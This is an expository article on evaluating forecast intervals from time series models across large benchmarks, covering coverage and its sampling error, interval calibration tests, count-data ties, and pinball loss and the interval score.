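# Evaluating Forecast Intervals Across Many Datasets: Coverage, Width and Pinball Loss

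## Interval forecasts and how benchmarks test them

An interval forecast is a range of values that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. It accompanies or replaces a single best guess, and is useful when a decision depends on how bad things could plausibly get. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *$t_0$*, a report on a forecasting model of that name, give staffing and energy trading as examples. The stated probability is often wrong. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, noted that such ranges tend to be too narrow, because models often predict new data less accurately than they fit old data. Researchers therefore check whether a model's ranges contain the actual outcome as often as stated, and they now do this on dozens of datasets at once.

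An electricity utility that records demand every hour has a time series, a list of readings in time order. Suppose that at midnight it needs a forecast for each hour of the coming day. A point forecast gives one number per hour, such as 900 megawatts for 6 p.m. A quantile forecast gives a value that demand should fall below with a stated probability, called the quantile level. If the 0.1 quantile for 6 p.m. is 820 megawatts and the 0.9 quantile is 1,010, demand should have a 10% chance of being below 820 and a 10% chance of being above 1,010.

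The range from 820 to 1,010 is a central interval, because the outcome is as likely to fall below it as above it. It need not be symmetric around 900, and here it extends further above 900 than below. Its nominal level, the share of outcomes it should contain, is 80%. In papers, the nominal level is written as 1 − α, where α is the share that should fall outside, so the ends of the interval are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. These levels are 0.1 and 0.9 for an 80% interval, and 0.025 and 0.975 for a 95% interval.

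The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the forecast covers, here 24 hourly steps. The forecast origin is the point where the known data stop, and a window is one origin plus the outcomes that follow it over the horizon. A task specifies a dataset, a horizon, a set of windows and a metric. Forecasting hourly demand 24 steps ahead and forecasting it 168 steps ahead are therefore separate tasks. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with common rules.

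Benchmarks also need a baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. With a daily season, it predicts that demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow will equal demand at 6 p.m. today, and a week-long forecast repeats the last known day seven times. This method takes almost no computation, so a model that cannot beat it is hard to justify.

### Four ways to produce an interval

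Many models on recent leaderboards are pretrained forecasters, called time series foundation models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that have trained on data from several fields and can forecast unfamiliar series without retraining. Some, such as Timer-XL and TTM, give only single values, or point forecasts (*Beyond Point Forecasts*, 2026). *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a point forecast as if all its probability were on one value, which is equivalent to an interval of zero width. The others attach probabilities to their forecasts, and *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models into four kinds.

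Some models output a fitted density. For 6 p.m., such a model returns the parameters of a probability curve, such as the centre, spread and tail weight of a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. The 80% interval runs from the point with a tenth of the area below it to the point with a tenth above it. Lag-Llama works this way, and Toto 1.0 mixes several such curves. Any quantile can be computed from the curve, but the chosen family of distributions limits its shape. A single Student-t curve has one peak, so it cannot match the two-peaked distribution of demand on a day when a large factory may or may not close.

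Chronos-T5 divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each, much as a language model does for words. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin until the total reaches 0.1 gives the 0.1 quantile, which is the lower end of the interval, but its precision is limited by the width of the bins. TabPFN-TS also uses bins, but it spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin, so a quantile can fall between the bin's edges.

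Direct quantile models, such as TiRex, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2, output one value for each quantile level on a fixed list instead of a distribution. They are trained with the pinball loss, which scores each quantile forecast separately against the outcome.

Finally, Sundial generates sampled paths, which here are complete 24-hour demand curves. To get an interval for 6 p.m., one collects the 6 p.m. value from every path and sorts these values. Of 100 values, about ten lie below the 0.1 quantile but only two or three lie below the 0.025 quantile, so the ends of a 95% interval rest on very few samples. However, the paths also show whether high demand at 6 p.m. tends to come with high demand at 7 p.m., which can't be learned from separate quantiles for each hour.

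Direct quantile output is now the most common design. Nine of the twelve models that Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested in *It's TIME* use it, and Meyer and colleagues describe it as simpler than sampling and needing less computation. It also limits which intervals an evaluator can test. TiRex, for example, outputs only the nine deciles (the quantiles at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9), so it provides an 80% interval directly but not a 95% interval, which requires the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles that its training never covered.

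Software often returns a value even for quantile levels that the model does not predict. The t0-alpha model predicts five levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and for any level further out its released package returns the nearest of the five. Meyer and colleagues measured the effect on GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark. When they requested the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the first and 89.3% fell below the second. The nominal 98% interval was therefore identical to the 80% interval, and it contained about 78% of outcomes. When they extended the forecasts with exponential tails, drawn through the two outermost quantiles on each side, the figures became 1.6% and 98.4%. Chronos-2 avoids the problem by training on 21 levels that include 0.01 and 0.99.

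The widest central interval that a decile-only model supplies directly is 80%, so comparing 95% intervals across such models partly means comparing their extrapolation rules. The large benchmarks score forecasts at the nine deciles.

### The rolling-origin test

A single outcome, such as demand at 6 p.m., can't confirm or refute an 80% interval, because even a good one misses about one time in five. A test needs many forecasts, and a rolling-origin test generates them from existing historical data.

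Suppose the utility has two years of hourly readings, 17,520 in all, and wants hourly forecasts for the next week. That is 168 steps, the horizon *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses for hourly energy demand.

1. Set aside the last tenth of the series, 1,752 hours, for testing. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, hold out the same share of each dataset.
2. Cut the series where the test period begins. The model receives the readings before the cut and none after it. It may also receive facts about the future that a real forecaster would have, such as the dates of public holidays.
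3. Record the model's quantile forecasts for each of the next 168 hours.
4. Compare these forecasts with the 168 actual readings and score them.
5. Move the cut forward by 168 hours, so that the week just scored joins the history, and repeat until less than a full week remains.

The utility's data yields ten windows, or 1,680 pairs of interval and outcome, with 72 hours left over. The windows do not overlap because the forecast start moves forward by one full horizon each time. A pretrained forecaster stays the same throughout but receives a longer history for each window.

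Splitting the series into training and test data only once would take less computation, but Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. For example, if the only test week contained a storm, a model with needlessly wide intervals would score better.

Longer horizons leave fewer windows. *TS-ICL* (2026) lists 112 windows at a horizon of 24 hours, 16 at 168 hours and 8 at 336 hours for an hourly dataset from TIME, the benchmark that Qiao and colleagues built. All three horizons cover the same 2,688 hours, but at the longest the forecasts have only eight starting times, and errors within one window tend to be correlated.

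The computation required also limits the number of windows. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to 10 for datasets of 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. A large dataset still supplies thousands of outcomes from one window, but if its series cover the same dates, they also share whatever was unusual about those dates.

### How the benchmarks grew

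For several years researchers compared deep-learning forecasters on a small collection of long-horizon datasets, including ETT (measurements from electricity transformers), electricity consumption, road traffic and weather. Shchur and colleagues count nine datasets and 36 tasks in the collection, all for point forecasts. *Zeus* (2026) still uses it and reports point errors at the customary horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Qiao and colleagues object to applying such horizons to every dataset, because the useful range of a forecast depends on the application. For example, 720 steps cover 30 days of hourly readings but nearly two years of daily ones.

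Other researchers worked on probabilistic forecasts, mostly over short horizons. *ProbTS*, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang, Wen and colleagues, tested both groups' methods at short and long horizons. Methods built for long-range point forecasts lost their advantage at short horizons, and several probabilistic methods did much worse at long ones. Each group had been choosing its designs based on the tests it happened to run.

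Three larger benchmarks now score quantiles and point forecasts together.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Tasks | Horizons | Forecasts scored | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon collection | 9 | 36 | several per dataset | point | Shchur and colleagues |
| GIFT-Eval | 23 | 97 | up to three per dataset and frequency | point and quantile | Aksu and colleagues |
| fev-bench | 96 | 100 | one per dataset | point and quantile | Shchur and colleagues |
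| TIME | 50 | 98 | one or three per dataset | point and quantile | Qiao and colleagues |

GIFT-Eval holds about 144,000 series and 177 million data points, sampled anywhere from every ten seconds to once a year. Its forecast horizons range from 6 to 900 steps. Aksu and colleagues set a short horizon and multiplied it by 10 for the medium horizon and by 15 for the long one, except in well-known datasets with established horizons. Zeus lists the resulting tasks as 55 short, 21 medium and 21 long.

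Shchur and colleagues chose not to reuse datasets at several horizons in fev-bench. They argue that doing so creates correlated tasks that add little new information, and they preferred to use their 100 tasks for variety. Of these tasks, 46 supply extra inputs such as prices or promotions. Their objection has some merit, since 42 of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks repeat data that also appear at a short horizon. But studying how intervals behave as the horizon grows requires those repeats.

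Papers sometimes report different sizes for the same benchmark. GIFT-Eval's designers count 23 datasets in it, but Shchur and colleagues count 55, apparently because they treat the same data at hourly and daily frequency as two datasets. They also list 50 tasks for TIME, while the paper that introduced it lists 98. Benchmarks can also be compared by their number of windows. *Tafsut* (2026) reports 371,330 for GIFT-Eval and 235,039 for fev-bench, and *TS-ICL* reports roughly 110,000 for TIME.

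The benchmarks also draw on different domains. Energy, cloud computing and retail account for 66 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench, while nature and economics account for 30 of the 50 in TIME. In GIFT-Eval, economic and financial data make up about 69% of the series, but energy data make up nearly half of the observations. Averaging over series would therefore weight the domains quite differently from averaging over observations.

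TIME addresses another worry, that pretrained forecasters may already have been trained on the test data. It uses 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. *Toto 2.0* (2026) points out that TIME leaves out ETTh1, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, which had circulated in training collections for years. Qiao and colleagues describe TIME as free from leakage. Shchur and colleagues reply that developers could train future models on TIME too, so it relies on them to disclose their training data, as the other two benchmarks do.

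Live benchmarks deal with leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for 186 energy series, but its probabilistic scoring is still at the planning stage. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of activity on 400 software repositories at nine quantile levels. In its February 2026 snapshot, the seasonal naive forecast had the fifth-best average rank of the eleven listed models on point error but the worst on a score across all the quantiles. LiveHouse-TS, from August 2026, covers 17 datasets in 11 domains, and Wen and colleagues report that its rankings differ from those on fixed benchmarks.

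These live projects are still small. New static benchmarks continue to appear, including *CovNovBench* (2026), which runs six pretrained models on 88,476 series. GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME remain the common reference points. *Timestral* (October 2026), for example, reports its model's results on all three. By late November, the GIFT-Eval leaderboard listed 61 models that forecast without training on the task, and the fev-bench one listed 39.

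The main scores on these leaderboards combine all nine quantiles into one number per task. Evaluating the 80% interval separately involves three numbers per task. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval, width is the distance between its two ends, and pinball loss scores each end against the outcome. On GIFT-Eval that makes 291 numbers for every model. Widths are in megawatts on one task and units sold on another, and a model can easily do better than another on one measure and worse on the next.

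## Empirical coverage and how precisely it can be measured

Coverage is a count divided by a total. For n outcomes y₁, ..., yₙ and intervals that run from lᵢ to uᵢ, it is

C = (1/n) Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ},

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the utility's 80% intervals contain 1,310 of its 1,680 hourly readings, coverage is 78.0%. The coverage gap, which is coverage minus the nominal level, is then −2.0 percentage points.

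A single quantile forecast has a coverage too, the share of outcomes at or below it:

C(q) = (1/n) Σ 1{yᵢ ≤ ŷᵢ(q)}.

This share should equal the quantile level q. Ties aside, the coverage of an 80% interval is C(0.9) − C(0.1), so errors at the two ends can cancel. Suppose 2% of readings fall below the lower end and 18% above the upper end. The interval covers exactly 80%, but both ends are too low. If the utility keeps enough generating capacity to meet the 0.9 quantile, it runs short in 18% of hours instead of the 10% it expects.

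Meyer and colleagues therefore report coverage for each quantile level as well as each interval. Their GIFT-Eval results for t0-alpha, and for two other models on a subset of 12 tasks, give the following split for the 80% interval.

| Model and tasks | Below the interval | Inside | Above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, all 97 tasks | 10.9% | 78.4% | 10.7% |
| t0-alpha, 12 tasks | 9.1% | 79.8% | 11.1% |
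| TiRex, 12 tasks | 9.9% | 79.4% | 10.7% |
| Chronos-2, 12 tasks | 15.8% | 74.4% | 9.8% |

Over all 97 tasks, t0-alpha misses about equally on both sides, so its intervals are slightly too narrow. On the 12 tasks, its coverage comes closest to 80%, partly because both ends of its intervals are a little too low and the two errors offset each other. For Chronos-2, the upper end is almost exactly right, and the whole shortfall comes from the lower end. Someone who saw only its 74.4% coverage might widen the interval on both sides and make the upper end less accurate.

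The 50% interval of t0-alpha covered 47.8% of outcomes over the 97 tasks, and exactly half of the outcomes fell below its median. Meyer and colleagues checked eleven quantile levels, and coverage at each was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level. These figures pool all forecast steps, so large datasets dominate them. When each dataset was weighted equally, coverage was 0.4 to 2.5 points too low at every level from 0.2 upwards, which means that the predicted quantiles tended to be too low on the smaller datasets.

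### Summaries over several levels

Nine quantile levels on each of 97 tasks make 873 coverages per model, so researchers average them. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use two such averages to study calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the mean absolute gap over the nine deciles:

PCE = (1/9) Σ |q − C(q)|, for q = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

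The measure is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all the quantiles. As a rough guide, Adler and colleagues treat forecasts with values below 0.05 as much better calibrated than those with values above 0.15.

Centered calibration error (CCE) keeps the sign. It averages over four central intervals, with nominal levels s of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

CCE = (1/4) Σ (s − Cₛ),

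where Cₛ is the coverage of the interval with nominal level s. A positive value means that too many outcomes fell outside, so the forecaster was overconfident. The sign is the reverse of the coverage gap's, which is easy to trip over when comparing papers.

CCE alone can miss a serious fault. If the coverage of every decile is 8 points too low, as at the two ends of the utility's shifted interval, every central interval still has the right coverage, so CCE is 0 while PCE is 0.08. Gaps at different nominal levels can also cancel. On the 12 tasks, t0-alpha's 50% interval covered 51.3% and its 80% interval covered 79.8%. Nominal minus observed coverage therefore averages −0.55 points over the two levels, which indicates slight underconfidence even though the 80% interval covered slightly too little. The same average for Chronos-2 is about +5.9 points, with the coverage of both intervals well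 below their nominal levels.

Adler and colleagues computed both measures for five pretrained forecasters and two models fitted to each dataset, ARIMA (a classical statistical method) and N-BEATS (a neural network). On five of the six datasets, the pretrained models had a PCE near or below 0.05 and were not consistently over- or underconfident, while ARIMA and N-BEATS were generally underconfident. On the sixth, a dataset of monthly patent counts, every model was overconfident and had a high PCE. Adler and colleagues also attached new output layers to the pretrained models. Layers that output a normal distribution were consistently underconfident. Student-t, mixture and quantile layers had lower errors, which were similar to one another.

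### Sampling error

Even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals will rarely cover exactly 80% of a finite sample. If misses are independent and the true coverage is p, the standard error of coverage measured over n forecast steps is √(p(1 − p)/n). A task with 20 windows of 96 hourly steps has n = 1,920. At p = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/1,920), or about 0.9 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a coverage between 78.2% and 81.8%.

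Misses within a window are usually not independent. If a cold snap begins shortly after the forecast origin, demand may stay above the interval for the next day and a half, and those 36 misses reflect one event. To see what this does to the standard error, suppose that the misses at any two steps of the same window have correlation ρ. Each of the m steps contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the number of misses, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of steps adds ρp(1 − p). The total variance for the window is

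m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Correlation multiplies the variance by this factor, which is 1 + 95 × 0.3 = 29.5 for 96 steps and a correlation of 0.3. The 1,920 outcomes then carry as much information as 1,920/29.5, or about 65, independent ones. The standard error rises to √(0.16/65), about 5 percentage points, and the 95% range now runs from roughly 70% to 90%. Two models with measured coverage of 73% and 87% would both be compatible with a true coverage of 80%.

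Longer windows barely help, because the effective sample from 20 windows can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many steps each window has. The evaluator would need about 490 windows to bring the standard error down to one percentage point at the same correlation.

The 0.3 is an assumed average correlation over all pairs of steps in a window. Correlation usually falls as steps get further apart. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring steps, 0.81 two steps apart and so on, the design effect is about 17 and the standard error 3.8 points. If it starts at 0.3 and falls in the same way, the design effect is only 1.8 and the standard error 1.2 points. To avoid assuming a value, an evaluator can compute coverage separately for each window and divide the standard deviation of these coverages by the square root of the number of windows. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the 20 window coverages would have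 a standard deviation of about 22 points, and 22/√20 gives the same standard error of 5 points.

This shortcut assumes that the windows are independent, but overlapping windows are not. If the utility moves the origin forward one hour at a time through the same 1,920 hours, it gets 1,825 windows and 175,200 pairs of interval and outcome. The simple formula then gives a standard error of 0.1 points, but there are still only 1,920 outcomes, most of them counted 96 times. Adler and colleagues used every possible starting point in their test data, so six heart-rate series, each with 744 readings, supplied 1,800 forecasts in total.

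Correlation between related series also makes measured coverage less precise. If a model forecasts one day ahead for 1,000 shops, all for the same day, and the misses of any two shops have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 1,000 outcomes are then equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the standard error is 9 percentage points. This matters most for the large datasets in fev-bench, which have only one window each.

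Published differences in coverage are often small compared with errors of this size. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) compared five ways of building 90% intervals around electricity price forecasts for New South Wales, at four horizons from 15 minutes to an hour. With about 2,400 intervals per horizon, the twenty coverages lay between 88.6% and 91.1%. If misses were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points, and the lowest coverage would look like a real shortfall. A design effect of 4 would double the standard error, and then none of the twenty would differ clearly from 90%.

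The same caution applies to the 12-task comparison above. If coverage on each task had an independent standard error of 5 points, the average over the twelve tasks would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Chronos-2's 5.6-point shortfall would be well above that, but t0-alpha and TiRex are only 0.4 points apart, so their order would be far less certain. Models that forecast the same outcomes tend to miss the same ones, so the difference between their coverages is somewhat more precise than either coverage alone.

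Sampling error also pushes PCE upwards, because absolute gaps can't cancel. With an effective sample of 65 at each level, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected PCE of about 0.04, close to the 0.05 that Adler and colleagues use as a rough mark. With 1,920 independent outcomes, it would be about 0.008. A short test can therefore make a good forecaster look mediocre on PCE. CCE does not have this bias.

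### Christoffersen's tests

Clustered misses make coverage harder to measure and can also be a fault in the forecasts. If the utility forecasts each day's peak demand one day ahead with an interval of the same width all year, the interval may cover 80% of days overall and still miss most days during a cold snap. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall frequency and assumed errors of constant variance, even where the variance clearly changed.

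Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, state the three hypotheses of Christoffersen's framework in terms of a series of hits and misses. Unconditional coverage means that misses occur with probability α. Independence means that past misses don't help predict later ones. Conditional coverage combines both, so the probability of a miss is α whatever happened before.

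Each test is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two probability models fit the same hits and misses. For the frequency, let x be the number of misses among n forecasts and π = x/n. The statistic is

LR(frequency) = 2 [x ln(π/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − π)/(1 − α))].

The test statistic is 0 when the observed miss rate equals α. If misses are independent and each has probability α, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

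The independence test uses pairs of consecutive forecasts. Suppose the utility has 200 such pairs of days. Of the 160 days that followed a hit, 24 were misses, a rate of 15%. Of the 40 days that followed a miss, 16 were misses, a rate of 40%. The overall miss rate is 40 in 200, exactly the 20% expected of an 80% interval, so the frequency statistic is 0. The independence statistic compares the fit of two separate miss rates, 15% and 40%, with that of a single rate of 20%. It is 11.1, which exceeds the same threshold of 3.84. The joint statistic is the sum of the two, also 11.1, and exceeds its threshold of 5.99, so the intervals fail the joint test even though their coverage is exactly 80%.

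The independence test checks only whether a miss depends on the outcome one step earlier. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it inappropriate for intraday data, where volatility follows a regular daily pattern. They considered a regression-based test and a modified version of the independence test instead. Hourly electricity demand also follows a daily pattern, so if the intervals are too narrow at every morning peak, the misses recur 24 steps apart.

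Dumitrescu and colleagues split the series into blocks and count the misses in each. For an 80% interval and blocks of 25 forecasts, the counts should follow a binomial distribution with mean 5 and variance 4. Clustered misses raise the variance, even when the misses in a cluster are several steps apart. In simulations with 1% miss rates and small samples, Christoffersen's joint test rejected correct forecasts less often than its stated 5%, while the block test rejected them close to 5% of the time.

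All of this suits one-step forecasts, where the outcome of each forecast is known before the next one starts. At longer horizons, even an ideal forecaster produces clustered misses. If the utility issues a 24-hour-ahead forecast every hour, successive forecasts share 23 hours of events that neither could anticipate, and a storm in those hours can push both outcomes outside their intervals. *Online Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) showed for a broad class of series that the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) allows for this dependence by counting it against the forecaster only when hits more than h − 1 steps apart depend on each other.

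Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proposed a remedy for tests of full probability distributions that also applies to hits and misses. For a horizon of h steps, the evaluator splits the series into h sub-series, each taking every h-th forecast, so that the forecasts within a sub-series no longer share unforeseen events. The evaluator then tests each sub-series at a significance level of 5% divided by h, and the forecaster fails if any test rejects. For 1,680 hourly forecasts at a horizon of 24 hours, this means 24 tests on 70 forecasts each, at a level of about 0.2%. Diebold and colleagues considered the resulting loss of power minor for the huge datasets of high-frequency finance.

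Benchmarks have far fewer forecasts to test. When windows don't overlap, the forecasts for a given step, such as the 96th, are a full horizon apart, but a task with 20 windows has only 20 of them. Even a simple test of miss frequency at the 5% level would accept one to eight misses, which is coverage between 60% and 95%. Running the independence test along the 96 steps within a window doesn't help, because the errors at those steps are affected by the same early surprises, so even an ideal forecaster would fail.

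### Intervals with correct coverage and no information

An interval that is infinitely wide 80% of the time and empty otherwise has a coverage of 80%. Taylor (2021), in *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*, gives a version that also misses equally often on each side. For an 80% interval, the forecaster draws a random number each day and issues a range that contains every possible outcome with probability 0.8, a range entirely above all possible outcomes with probability 0.1, and a range entirely below them with probability 0.1. A tenth of outcomes fall below the lower end, a tenth fall above the upper end, and the misses come at random, so the forecast passes Christoffersen's tests even though it is useless.

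Taylor's solution extends a test by Engle and Manganelli for single quantiles, and also checks whether misses depend on the interval's endpoints. Here the endpoints completely determine whether the interval misses, so anyone who sees them knows the outcome in advance. Such forecasts would score poorly on the pinball loss, but Taylor gives three reasons why calibration tests should detect them too. A forecaster who games the test may be preferred to a competitor who has a better score but fails the test. A forecaster who games it only some of the time may do well on both the test and the score. Finally, some evaluations measure only calibration. Taylor concedes that there may be other tricks the new test would not detect.

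An ordinary model can have a milder form of the same problem if it ignores recent data and always forecasts the long-run distribution of the series. Both Meyer and colleagues and Adler and colleagues point out that such a model can still be calibrated. For example, the utility could use the middle 80% of last year's readings as its interval for every hour. If this year resembles last year, coverage will be near 80%, but the interval will be the same at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m.

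Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage*, avoid this by comparing models on conditional coverage, the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval given what was known at the time. They estimate this probability for each forecast and penalise its distance from the nominal level. The method needs a lot of data. They applied it to forecasts of how badly the US economy might do, with one established model as the benchmark. No competitor beat the benchmark on quarterly GDP growth, but some did on monthly industrial production at a horizon of one quarter. Corradi and colleagues think the larger sample is the likely reason.

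### Ties and repeated zeros

In count data, outcomes often fall exactly on an endpoint of the interval, which almost never happened in the cases discussed so far. Suppose a shop sells none of an item on 70% of days, one on 15%, two on 8%, and three or more on 7%. A forecast based on these exact probabilities has a 0.1 quantile of 0 and a 0.9 quantile of 2. The interval from 0 to 2 covers 93% of days if ties count as covered, as they do in the formulas at the start of this section and in those of Adler and colleagues. If ties count as misses, only the days with one sale are covered, and coverage is 15%. Neither figure is near the nominal 80%, even though the forecast is perfect.

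Summary measures of coverage have the same problem. In this example, the quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.7 are all 0, so each has a coverage of 70% when ties count as covered. The forecast is perfect, but its PCE is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.15 that Adler and colleagues associate with poor calibration.

Many models output decimals even for counts, which makes measured coverage erratic. An interval from −0.02 to 2.1 covers 93% of days, but one from 0.03 to 2.1 covers 23% because it misses every day without a sale. The difference of 0.05 units between their lower bounds has no practical importance to a shopkeeper. Rounding the forecasts to whole numbers before scoring removes this particular effect.

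Easy-to-predict zeros can also raise overall coverage when the other intervals are poor. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and any reasonable model forecasts a range from 0 to 0 for those hours. If half of the hours are dark and count as covered, a model whose daytime intervals cover only 60% has an overall coverage of 80%. Leaving out the dark hours gives the daytime figure of 60%.

For count data, a sounder check is to report both the share of outcomes strictly below each quantile forecast and the share at or below it. If the forecast is correct, its quantile level lies between the two shares, apart from sampling error. For the shop's 0.9 quantile, the shares are 85% and 93%, which is consistent with a correct forecast. For its 0.1 quantile, they are 0% and 70%, a range so wide that the check reveals little. On such series, the check is only meaningful for the upper quantiles.

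## Pinball loss and the interval score

Coverage treats a miss of 1 megawatt the same as a miss of 200. The pinball loss measures how far the outcome was from a quantile forecast, and weights the distance differently on each side. For an outcome y and a forecast ŷ of the quantile at level q, it is

L = max{q(y − ŷ), (1 − q)(ŷ − y)}.

Suppose the utility forecasts a 0.9 quantile of 1,010 megawatts for demand at 6 p.m. If demand reaches 1,060, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45. If demand is 960, the forecast is also off by 50, but the loss is only 0.1 × 50 = 5. At the 0.5 level the two weights are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error. Lower values are better, and the loss is in the units of the data.

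### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

The unequal weights make sense when having too little stock costs a different amount than having too much. Suppose a shop loses 9 euros of profit for every unit it runs short and 1 euro for every unit left unsold. If it orders ŷ units and customers want y, its cost is ten times the pinball loss at the 0.9 level. AWS recommends the loss for such cases in the documentation of its forecasting service.

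One more unit earns the shop 9 euros if it sells and costs 1 euro if it doesn't. Ordering more therefore pays until there is a 90% chance that the existing order already covers demand. At that point the expected gain, 0.1 × 9, equals the expected cost, 0.9 × 1. In general, the best order is the quantile at the level

q = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

When each unit of shortage costs 19 times as much as each unit of surplus, forecasting the 0.95 quantile minimizes expected cost. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) uses the same level in its example of a retailer. A retailer that always stocks up to calibrated 0.95 quantile forecasts of weekly demand runs out in at most 5% of weeks.

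Calculus gives the same answer. Let f be the probability density of the outcome and F(ŷ) the probability that the outcome is at most ŷ. The expected loss is

E(ŷ) = q ∫ (y − ŷ) f(y) dy + (1 − q) ∫ (ŷ − y) f(y) dy,

where the first integral runs over outcomes above ŷ and the second over outcomes below it. Moving ŷ also moves the boundary between the two integrals, but the distance there is zero, so this has no effect on the derivative. What remains is

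E′(ŷ) = −q(1 − F(ŷ)) + (1 − q)F(ŷ) = F(ŷ) − q.

The slope is negative where F(ŷ) is below q and positive where it is above q, so the expected loss is lowest where F(ŷ) = q, at the q-quantile. A forecaster therefore expects the best score from reporting the q-quantile of the distribution they believe. Scores with this property are called proper.

The argument also works for counts. For the shop that sells none of an item on most days, F is 0.85 between one and two units and 0.93 just above two. The slope of the expected loss for the 0.9 quantile therefore changes from −0.05 to +0.03 at two units, so two is the best forecast. Ties don't affect the argument, because an outcome equal to the forecast has a loss of 0. Moving the lower end of the shop's interval from −0.02 to 0.03 sharply reduced its coverage, but changes the expected pinball loss at that end by only 0.016 units.

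However, the true quantile has the lowest pinball loss only on average. At high levels, most outcomes produce a small loss and a few produce a large one, so a short test may include no large losses. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with one whose standard deviation was 0.85 instead of 1. At the 0.9 level, the narrower forecast had the lower loss in 59% of tests with four outcomes and 29% of tests with 100. The expected losses differ by only about 2%.

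Some costs don't grow in proportion to the forecast error. In *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) describe the decision whether to take a preventive action, such as expanding a hospital before a possible surge of patients. If expansion costs 1 million euros and an unprepared surge costs 10 million, the hospital should expand when the 0.9 quantile of patient numbers exceeds its capacity. A forecast error costs the hospital money only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of that threshold. The pinball loss adds up such threshold losses over all possible thresholds, weighting them equally, so a model with a lower pinball loss can still be worse for a hospital with one fixed capacity.

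### From two pinball losses to the interval score

A central interval consists of two quantile forecasts, so one can score it by adding their losses. Suppose it runs from l to u, with nominal level 1 − α. If the outcome falls inside, the two losses are

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l).

The outcome cancels, leaving a multiple of the width. If the outcome falls above the interval, the sum is

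(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u),

and an outcome below the interval adds l − y in the same way. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972:

interval score = (2/α) × (pinball loss of the lower end + pinball loss of the upper end)
= width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval).

For an 80% interval from 10 to 20, 2/α = 10, so the interval score is 10 times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. An outcome of 15 gives a loss of 0.5 at each end and a score of 10, the width of the interval. An outcome of 12 gives losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and again a score of 10. An outcome of 23 gives losses of 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 at the lower end and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at the upper end, and a score of 40. The direct calculation also gives 40, since the width is 10 and the miss of 3 adds 30.

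Other proper scores for central intervals can be made by counting the lower endpoint's loss twice, or by applying the same increasing function to the outcome and both endpoints before computing the losses. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) asked which additional properties single out Winkler's score. They call a score consistent if forecasters minimise its expected value by reporting the interval they believe in. Under mild conditions, every such score is a sum of two generalised quantile losses. Brehmer and Gneiting impose two requirements on scores in this family.

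Translation invariance means that adding the same number to the outcome and both endpoints leaves the score unchanged, so a forecast of next week's deaths scores the same as the matching forecast of the running total. Symmetry means that reversing all the signs leaves the score unchanged, so a forecast of net electricity imports scores the same as one of net exports. Together these requirements leave only the interval score, up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of a term that depends only on the outcome. Neither change affects which forecast has the lower expected score.

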